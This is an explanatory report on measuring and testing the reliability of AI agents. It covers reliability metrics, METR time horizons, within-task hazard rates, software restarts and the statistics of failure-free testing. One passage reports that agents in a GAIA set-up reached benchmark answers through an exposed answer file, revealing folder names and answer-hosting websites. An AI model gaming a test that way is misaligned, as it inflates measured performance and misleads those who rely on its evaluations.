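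### How reliability changed between models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied what happens when the model changes and the tasks stay the same. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents worked on 26 tasks at the simulated airline desk, which are part of a benchmark called τ-bench, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of research problems that require web browsing and work with files. Within each benchmark, all the models used the same scaffold.

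The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics between them.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats or tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the request |
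| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

Besides running each task five times normally and also with reworded requests, the researchers changed the format of the data in some runs and made tools fail with a probability of 20% in others. They asked each agent how confident it was after it finished, and used a language model to judge rule violations. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

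Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency and discrimination did not. The tracker shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, the models added for the final version of the study. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

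Averages from the tracker's leaderboard show where agents differ:

| | Three least accurate agents | Three most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 79% |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Robustness could hardly rise because it was already near its maximum of 1. About four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, and much of that may result from the difference in accuracy. The predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At 90% confidence, (c − y)² is 0.01 for a success and 0.81 for a failure. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would therefore score 0.38 at 24% accuracy and 0.82 at 79% accuracy, even though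 it would be no better at recognising its own failures.

Discrimination is a better test of that ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The three least accurate agents averaged 0.57 and the three most accurate averaged 0.62. The Princeton group's conclusion looks even stronger by this measure than by the overall scores.

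### Newer models do fail less often

However, the Princeton score measures something different from what growth models predict. In software engineering, reliability improves when failures become rarer. The Princeton metrics try to separate reliability from accuracy, so an agent that fails the same task five times out of five gets a perfect score for consistency, while a growth model would count five failures.

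By the older definition, successive models have become more reliable on these tasks. The 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, and the newer models are generally more accurate. Rule violations also became rarer. The three least accurate agents broke a rule on about 21% of tasks, and the three most accurate on about 3%. Because the tasks and the scaffold stayed the same, most of this improvement should come from the models.

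An airline would benefit from having fewer wrong refunds and from being able to predict which refunds will go wrong, so it can send those to staff. With a newer model, it would have far fewer wrong refunds, but it might find them almost as hard to predict as before.

Some of the measured improvement may not be real. The Princeton group found three ways for agents to reach the answers in its GAIA set-up. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, some folder names revealed which benchmark was running, and many agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The group closed these routes for the final version. Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. The group dropped 24 of the 50 tasks in the τ-bench airline set because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys. Accuracy rose significantly on the remaining 26.

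A higher average success rate can also hide new failures. Suppose an old model succeeds on 70% of the airline's tasks and its replacement on 80%. The old model might have handled all of the remaining 20% correctly. Customers with those requests would see the agent get worse, and staff who had learned where the old model failed would check the wrong tasks. To detect these new failures, the airline would have to run both models on the same tasks and compare the results task by task.

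### Growth models and real agent records

Testing a growth model properly would require the failure history of one agent product through a series of repairs, along with how much the product was used in each period. Pan and colleagues found no public collection of such records for agents built on language models.

Two papers cover related ground, but neither shows whether agents become more reliable as their failures are fixed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent's run as a chain of steps, with fixed probabilities of moving from each type of step to another, to success or to failure. It derives the Goel-Okumoto formula as a limiting case of this chain when failures are rare. The chain's predictions came within about five percentage points of the observed success rates in seven controlled sets of runs. But the agents stayed the same throughout those tests, so the results don't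 show the effect of repairs.

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) followed six agents on one company's platform for 15 days. The company combined 20 signals, including response times and the consistency of outputs, into a health score out of 100. In about 77% of cases, the score was lower eight hours later. The score is the company's own index, not a count of failures, so this is only weak evidence that an agent may get worse between repairs. The growth models above assume instead that a program stays the same until someone changes it.

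The best field data on a comparable AI system come from self-driving cars. California required companies testing on public roads to report the miles driven and each disengagement, when the car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements reported by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Estimated change per month in disengagements per mile | Clear evidence of a fall? |
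|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.8% | No |

If Cruise's trend held for the full two years, its disengagement rate fell by more than 80%. So an AI system can show reliability growth in the field while its developers keep changing it. Repairs may not be the only cause, since the companies could also have changed their routes or fleets. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of failure, because a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over.

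Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's disengagement trend from no change after correcting for the variation in monthly counts, which was about twice what it would be if disengagements were independent. A standard analysis assumes independence and so misleadingly suggests a slight improvement.

An agent in regular use would produce enough failures for this kind of analysis. The airline's agent would fail 260 times in its first 10,000 requests, more than Waymo reported in two years. The airline would also have to recognise each failure and record which versions of the model, instructions and tools were running at the time.

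## Does the risk of failure rise or fall during a long task?

An agent's failure rate can change within a single task as well as over months of repairs. Suppose the airline asks its agent to rebook a tour group of 40 passengers after a cancelled flight. Mistakes may become more likely as the conversation fills up with old search results and earlier errors. Or the risk may be highest at the start, when the agent has to work out the fare rules and find seats, and fall once it has a working plan. Whether the risk rises or falls affects whether the airline should restart the agent halfway through, and how well short jobs predict performance on long ones.

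### Survival curves

A survival curve gives the probability, S(t), that a system is still working after time t. If the hazard rate λ is constant, S(t) = e^(−λt), and half of such systems fail within ln(2)/λ, their half-life. A system with a half-life of 10 hours has a 50% chance of lasting 10 hours. If it does, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 10, because its hazard rate doesn't depend on how long it has already run.

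The Weibull curve allows the hazard to change. It has a time scale s and a shape κ (kappa):

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

hazard at time t = (κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ − 1)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential again. The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Each doubling of the elapsed time multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ − 1), so the hazard falls by 24% with each doubling if κ is 0.6 and doubles if κ is 2.

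The three systems in this table all have a 50% chance of lasting 10 hours.

| Shape κ | Hazard per hour after 1 hour | Hazard per hour after 20 hours | Chance of lasting 1 hour | Chance of lasting 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling) | 0.104 | 0.032 | 84% | 35% |
| 1 (constant) | 0.069 | 0.069 | 93% | 25% |
| 2 (rising) | 0.014 | 0.277 | 99% | 6% |

For the same 50% point, a falling hazard makes a system worse at short jobs and better at very long ones.

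### METR's time horizons

Most of the evidence on agents and long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

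METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. The curve has the form:

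S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success declines. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem. A batch of 1,000 separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, since many people or agents could divide the work. By that standard, rebooking a tour group is a long task only to the extent that one passenger's seat affects the others'.

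Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at around 110 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

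*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

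The exact horizons depend heavily on estimates of how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these estimates as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but would barely change how fast they double. Horizons on real work may also be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer.

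### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent would have to get every step right, so doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, for example, would complete 81% of two-hour tasks.

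This makes it possible to calculate every other horizon from the 50% one. The horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times as long:

- 80% horizon: 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third
- 90% horizon: about a seventh
- 99% horizon: about a seventieth

Ord could check the first of these against METR's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. He considered this close enough to a third, given the noise in the measurements. His exponential curve also fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one parameter instead of two. Horizons were doubling every seven months in METR's data, so he calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

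People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that pooling people of different ability could produce the same result.

In a January blog post, *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton took this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task, and that the risk falls much more for people than for agents. He was cautious about this conclusion. The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for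 another seven, and he noted that the data could hardly separate a task's length from its difficulty.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February, Ord dropped the constant hazard as his best guess. Hamilton's results had persuaded him, mainly because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. These parameters clustered around 0.6 and had changed little over the years, so Ord attributed the longer time horizons to a hazard that had shrunk by the same proportion at every point in a task.

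The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference for an airline that wants 99% reliability. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes |
| METR's curve, β = 0.8 | 1.8 hours | 1.9 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |

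With a few hundred tasks, it would be difficult to tell the last two curves apart, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of nearly four. In the fits that Ord discusses, they differed by a factor of 20, and he concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

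### How unequal tasks imitate a falling hazard

METR's data contain no task at two different lengths, so the short and long ends of the curve come from different tasks. Anyone who uses the curve to show how the risk of failure changes during a single task has to assume that tasks differ only in length.

Suppose instead that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. After three hours, the agent would still be on course in 74% of the easy tasks (e^(−0.3)) but only 5% of the hard ones (e^(−3)). Nearly all the surviving runs would be on easy tasks, so their average hazard would be close to 0.1 per hour.

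| Time | Success rate across all tasks | Easy tasks' share of surviving runs | Average hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 64% | 71% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 48% | 86% | 0.23 |
| 3 hours | 40% | 94% | 0.16 |

The average hazard falls by more than two-thirds, even though each task's hazard stays constant. A Weibull curve fitted to the success rates at one hour and three hours has a shape parameter of about 0.65, close to the values Hamilton found for agents.

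Engineers have known about this effect since at least 1963, when Proschan, a statistician at Boeing, studied air-conditioning failures in a fleet of aircraft. The pooled records seemed to show a falling failure rate, as if the equipment improved with use. He explained this with a theorem that a mixture of exponential distributions always has a failure rate that stays level or falls. Each aircraft could have its own constant rate, and the ones with high rates would have most of the early failures. A footnote in Ord's 2025 paper makes the same point about tasks.

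*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that the horizon curve reveals little about how the risk of failure changes during a task. If β is 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards reproduces METR's curve exactly. The paper also considers a model in which all tasks share one hazard pattern, rising or falling, scaled by each task's difficulty. In this model, a curve with β = 0.8 could come from tasks with any within-task shape of 0.8 or higher. The fitted curve therefore sets only a lower limit on the within-task shape, as do Hamilton's Weibull fits. More tasks would make the curve more precise but would not solve this problem.

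So Hamilton's shapes are compatible with hazards that fall, stay level or rise during a task. His comparison with people has the same problem, and it is further complicated because METR's human results come from many different people.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task can help because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. If every one-hour task has a 63.6% chance of success, two runs will both succeed 40% of the time (0.636²). If some tasks are easy and others hard, but the average is the same, two runs of a task will have the same result more often, and both will succeed more than 40% of the time.

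The next table compares the mixture of easy and hard tasks with a set of tasks that are all equally difficult and whose hazard really falls, with a shape parameter of 0.65. Single runs give the same success rates in both cases.

| Task length | One run succeeds (both cases) | Two runs both succeed: mixed tasks, constant hazards | Two runs both succeed: equal tasks, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
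| 1 hour | 64% | 48% | 40% |
| 3 hours | 40% | 28% | 16% |

METR's tasks differ in difficulty. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every one of those tasks, all six runs would have succeeded on fewer than 2% of them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models. Zhao reports their finding that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

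Unequal difficulty alone doesn't show whether the hazard changes within a task, but Zhao found a way to test this. Two runs of a one-hour task carry the first hour's risk twice. If the hazard is constant within each task, one run of a two-hour task carries the same total risk, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks. The pass^2 rate at one hour should therefore equal the single-run success rate at two hours. In the mixed example, both are 48%.

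If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two runs of a one-hour task are safer than one run of a two-hour task. The one-hour task's pass^2 rate, the chance that both runs succeed, will then match the single-run success rate on a task shorter than 120 minutes. If the hazard falls, the matching task will be longer than 120 minutes. With a within-task shape k, the matching length is 2^(1/k) hours.

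### The results for METR's agents

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data. The older one has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the newer one has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. In the main analyses, no model in either release showed clear evidence of a falling hazard.

Five models in the older release had a 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, of at least 100 minutes by Zhao's estimate. All five showed signs of a rising hazard, meaning that the risk of failure per minute grows as a task goes on. The table uses Zhao's estimates to show how long a single task would have to be for a model's chance of completing it to equal its chance of succeeding in both of two runs of a one-hour task. If the hazard were constant, that length would be 120 minutes.

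| Model | Matching length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 78 minutes | 69–102 |
| o3 | 79 minutes | 68–102 |
| GPT-5 | 74 minutes | 65–87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81 minutes | 67–104 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 71 minutes | 61–91 |

The differences look large, but the results depend on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm.

- Runs of the same task must be independent apart from the task's difficulty. If METR launches several runs together and a server breaks, they may all fail, and this extra agreement looks like a rising hazard. The table avoids part of the problem by comparing only runs from different batches. But a cause that affects every batch could still mislead.
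- The mixture of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. It might not be, because the people who design eight-hour tasks may choose different kinds of work from those who design five-minute ones.
- Success must follow METR's log-logistic curve, and the choice of which tasks to run repeatedly must not distort the mixture. If METR reran the hard long tasks more often, for instance, the estimates could shift.
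- A one-hour task must resemble the first hour of a longer task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and without it the results are not about what happens during a task at all.

The newer release gives weaker support. Of its ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, nine showed a rising hazard when Zhao used all pairs of runs. Only five had enough runs in separate batches for the stricter comparison, and three of those showed a rising hazard. None of the ten did when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human completion times, but that restriction removes most of the long tasks. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the newer set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

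Random errors in the human times probably don't explain the rising hazards, because in Zhao's analysis they push the estimates the other way. A more serious problem is that human time may be an uneven measure of difficulty for agents. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty increased steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as risky for the agent, Zhao's method will produce a rising hazard estimate even if the agent is as reliable in its last minute as in its first.

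Little evidence therefore remains that the risk of failure falls during a task. Some evidence suggests that it rises for the stronger agents of 2025, but METR's data can't show whether those agents got worse as they worked or whether the longer tasks were harder.

### Software aging and restarts

In ordinary software, engineers have seen the hazard rise within a single run. Code does not wear out, but the state of a running program, such as the contents of its memory, can deteriorate. *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation* (Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova) describes telephone billing programs that crashed or froze after running for a long time, and telephone switching software that gradually slowed down. It also cites a fatal failure of the Patriot missile-defence system that restarting the computer after every eight hours of running could have prevented.

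Engineers call this deterioration software aging and treat it with rejuvenation, a planned restart that clears the program's accumulated state before it fails. The restart makes the program unavailable for a while and may lose the work in its queue. Trivedi and colleagues modelled a server with a rising Weibull hazard. In their model, restarting on a fixed schedule lost more transactions than waiting for the queue to empty first. The restart interval that lost the fewest transactions was also much shorter than the one that kept the server available for the most time.

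Restarting only helps if the hazard rises. Take a 10-hour job that a system completes half the time, and suppose that engineers can restart it after five hours without losing any work. The chance of finishing is then the chance of lasting five hours, squared:

- rising hazard (κ = 2): 71%
- constant hazard (κ = 1): 50%
- falling hazard (κ = 0.6): 40%

The airline could make a costly mistake by relying on a fitted curve to decide whether to restart the agent. Because some jobs are easier than others, the curve can have a shape of 0.6 even when the hazard within each job is constant or rising. A restart would make no difference if the hazard is constant and would help if it is rising. It would do harm only if the hazard within each job falls, as the curve seems to imply.

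### Experiments on long conversations

An agent's context, the text that the scaffold feeds to the model at every step, grows during a task. If the agent books the wrong date for the fifth passenger, that error stays in the context and may influence the next 35 bookings. But the context also contains useful information, such as which flights are full, so a longer context could make the agent more reliable.

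*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) cites earlier simulations by Laban and colleagues in which errors compounded during a conversation. Its own experiment, based on the Stanford marshmallow test for children, measured when agents gave up on a commitment. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. Taking the early reward counted as a failure. The researchers ran the experiment 84,540 times with eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, while varying the agent's role, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

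About 6% of the runs failed at the first step, and the average hazard over the next 19 steps was well below 1% per step. These figures combine eight models and 64 sets of conditions, so the mixture problem could again explain the apparent fall. Agents playing a child who craves marshmallows may fail at once, leaving the more patient agents in the later steps. Some models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, also had far more early failures than others.

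There were also signs of deterioration. Among the runs that failed, the share in which the agent's final reasoning contradicted itself rose from 0.8% for early failures to 2.8% for late ones. Explanations that mentioned fatigue or boredom also became more common, though a model can write that it is tired of waiting even if nothing in it has worn out. Neither result shows that the hazard rose, because both come only from runs that had already failed. The task is also far simpler than real work, and Bogdanov and colleagues do not present it as a stand-in for what a deployed agent does.

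A better experiment would test an agent on the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests cutting one long task into nested parts, such as its first hour, its first two hours and the whole task, and running each part repeatedly. Researchers could also insert errors to see whether the agent recovers from them or makes more.

The airline could do something similar with 100 of its own rebookings whose correct answers are known, placing each one at random near the beginning, middle or end of a long conversation. Each position would then have a similar mix of easy and hard requests, and the agent would continue after a mistake so that the hard ones did not drop out. If failures became more common towards the end, the airline could start a new conversation after every few passengers and copy across only the notes the agent still needs.

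## How much testing would show that an agent is reliable enough?

Suppose the airline runs its agent on 100 rebookings whose correct answers it knows, and the agent gets every one right. An agent that fails 3% of the time would pass all 100 about one time in 20. The result is good evidence against a failure rate above 3%, but weak evidence that the rate is much lower. Engineers have a simple formula for how long a failure-free test must be to support a given claim. It applies to agents too, but its conditions are harder to meet for agents than for other software.

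### The rule for a failure-free test

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on a task. If the tasks are independent, it completes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the airline needs a test that an agent no better than p would pass with probability of at most 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

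n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 99% confidence that the failure probability p is at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, the number proposed for the reactor software. When p is small, the number of tests needed is about 4.6/p for 99% confidence and 3/p for 95%.

| Claimed failure probability | Clean tasks for 95% confidence | Clean tasks for 99% confidence | Time for 99% at 1,000 tasks a day |
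|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | Half a day |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 5 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 46 days |
| Below 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 12.6 years |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 12,600 years |

Small tests support only weak claims. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, calculates that 20 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 13.9%, and 50 show that it is below 5.8%. By the same formula, a perfect score on the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used would show only that an agent's failure rate is below 10.9%.

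An agent has a good chance of passing only if it fails much less often than the 1 in 1,000 tasks the requirement allows. One that fails once in 2,000 tasks meets the requirement but has only a 10% chance of completing 4,600 tasks without a failure. An agent that fails once in 10,000 has a 63% chance. The airline could allow one failure, but the test would then take about 6,600 tasks. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same statistics to AI systems that learn to control simulated robots, notes that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

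The airline's agent, with its hypothetical failure rate of 2.6%, could not realistically pass any of these tests, but the airline can measure that rate quite precisely. If the airline observed 260 failures in 10,000 requests, it could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.9%.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Flight control software has to meet far stricter requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure, and those testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

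Reliability growth models have the same problem. Butler and Finelli of NASA fitted one to the programs in which Nagel and Skrivan had found each coding mistake. For one program, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years.

They found an exception for software that receives inputs rarely but runs quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, because slower systems usually do more work on each input.

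Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. They took an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible. After a failure-free period of length t₀, her probability of a further failure-free period t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Five clean days would therefore give the airline only even odds of another five, and about a 1.4% chance of a clean year.

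An observer with good reasons to trust the software could be more optimistic, but most of her confidence would then come from those reasons rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers who test a program for 1,000 hours can conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million only if they believed almost the same thing before the test. A developer's record doesn't justify such a strong belief either. For someone who starts with no opinion, ten successes in ten projects give a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the strictest requirements.

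One solution is to design the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how this worked at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software that shuts down the reactor was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The reactor also had a simpler hardware shutdown system. A review of the whole plant found that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands was acceptable for the software, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for the hardware. Extensive testing later supported this figure for the software.

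Twenty years after their original analysis, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some requirements could not be demonstrated before a system went into use. But cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubts were increasingly about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the results were judged correctly. They also said they had never set a numerical limit, although others often credited them with one of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

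### An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day

An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day could support the 1-in-1,000 claim in five days if it made no mistakes. An agent that only just met this standard would still fail about once a day. That rate might be acceptable if each failure is a clumsy reply the customer can query, but not if it is a large wrongful payment. An agent that failed once in a million tasks would fail about once every three years, but it would take more than twelve years of testing without a mistake to support that claim.

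Unlike an aircraft maker, the airline could cheaply run many copies of the agent at once. With 1,000 copies serving simulated customers, it could complete 4.6 million tasks in less than five days. But someone would have to produce 4.6 million realistic requests and judge how the agent handled each one, which are the difficulties that Littlewood and Strigini described in 2011.

A proof that covers part of the agent's work could save far more testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes proving a program correct on most inputs and then sampling only from the rest. If the unproved inputs make up a share w of use and the program fails on a fraction q of them, its overall failure probability is w × q. Suppose the airline's payment tool enforces a refund limit that rules out serious overpayments on 99% of requests. To show that such overpayments happen less than once in a million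 requests, the airline would need to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 on the remaining 1%. This would take about 46,000 clean tests on those requests instead of 4.6 million on all of them. The proof would have to be correct, and the airline would have to know that the unproved share was 1%.

### Conditions for a valid test

Bishop and colleagues point out that doubts about the conditions of a test reduce confidence in its result. Suppose the airline is only 95% sure that its test was valid, and assumes nothing about the agent if it wasn't. Its confidence in the 1-in-1,000 claim would fall from 99% to 94% (0.95 × 0.99), and more testing of the same kind could not raise it above 95%.

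The test must have the same mix of tasks as actual use. Bereavement fares account for 5% of the airline's requests, so a representative test of 4,600 requests would include only about 230 about them. Even if the agent handled all 230 correctly, the airline could conclude with 99% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 2% of such requests. An agent that fails on 2% of bereavement requests and nothing else would just meet the 1-in-1,000 standard. If bereavement requests rose to half of the total, the same agent would fail on 1 in 100 requests.

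The outcomes must also be independent. If customers from the same cancelled flight arrive in groups of ten, and the agent treats everyone in a group the same way, 4,600 requests count as only 460 independent tests. That supports a claim of 1 failure in 100 requests rather than 1 in 1,000. Repeating the same tasks has a similar effect. Running 26 tasks five times each helps measure consistency, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle 130 different customers. Outcomes can also be linked when an agent remembers earlier conversations or a shared database goes down.

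Errors in judging the results can make the test too easy or too hard to pass. If the judge misses nine in ten failures, the airline needs ten times as many tasks with no recorded failure to support the same claim. If the judge wrongly marks one good result in 1,000 as a failure, even a perfect agent will almost certainly fail the 4,600-task test.

Finally, the agent must stay the same during the test and afterwards. An airline that changes models every six months can run about 182,500 tasks on each model. If it has to start collecting evidence again after each change, the lowest failure rate it can show with 99% confidence is about 1 in 40,000 tasks, and it can show this only at the end of the model's six months in use.

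### HIP-LLM and uncertain starting beliefs

The simple formula treats all tasks alike and leaves out anything the airline already knows about its agent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called HIP-LLM that accounts for both the differences between tasks and this existing knowledge. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, a description of what the assessor believes before seeing the results, and then updates it.

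The results of a Bayesian method can depend on the choice of prior. Suppose the agent fails on 3 of 10 bereavement requests. A common type of prior works like a number of imaginary past results, with α failures and β successes. The estimated failure rate is then:

(3 + α) / (10 + α + β)

An assessor who is unsure which prior to use might let α and β each range from 1 to 3. The estimate then ranges from 29% to 43%. With 300 failures in 1,000 requests, the same priors give a range of only 30.0% to 30.2%. HIP-LLM reports such ranges instead of picking one prior, which is why it calls its priors imprecise.

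The method also arranges tasks in a hierarchy. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues divided tasks into two domains, coding and reasoning, with two types of task in each. Types in the same domain share a prior, so good results on one raise the estimate for the other, especially if the other has little data. Results in one domain don't affect estimates in the other. The method then combines the estimates using the operational profile:

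overall success probability = Σ (domain's share of use) × Σ (type's share of the domain) × (success rate on the type)

The chance of completing n future tasks without a failure is this probability raised to the power n. For example, a model that succeeds 87% of the time has a 25% chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used four public benchmarks. MBPP contains basic Python problems and DS-1000 contains data science problems, while BoolQ and RACE-H test reading comprehension. They ran four models, starting a fresh session for each task. Because they had no records of real use, they based each benchmark's assumed share of use on its size.

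| Model | MBPP | DS-1000 | BoolQ | RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 44.0% | 49.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 42.0% | 90.9% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 49.3% | 90.0% | 84.0% |
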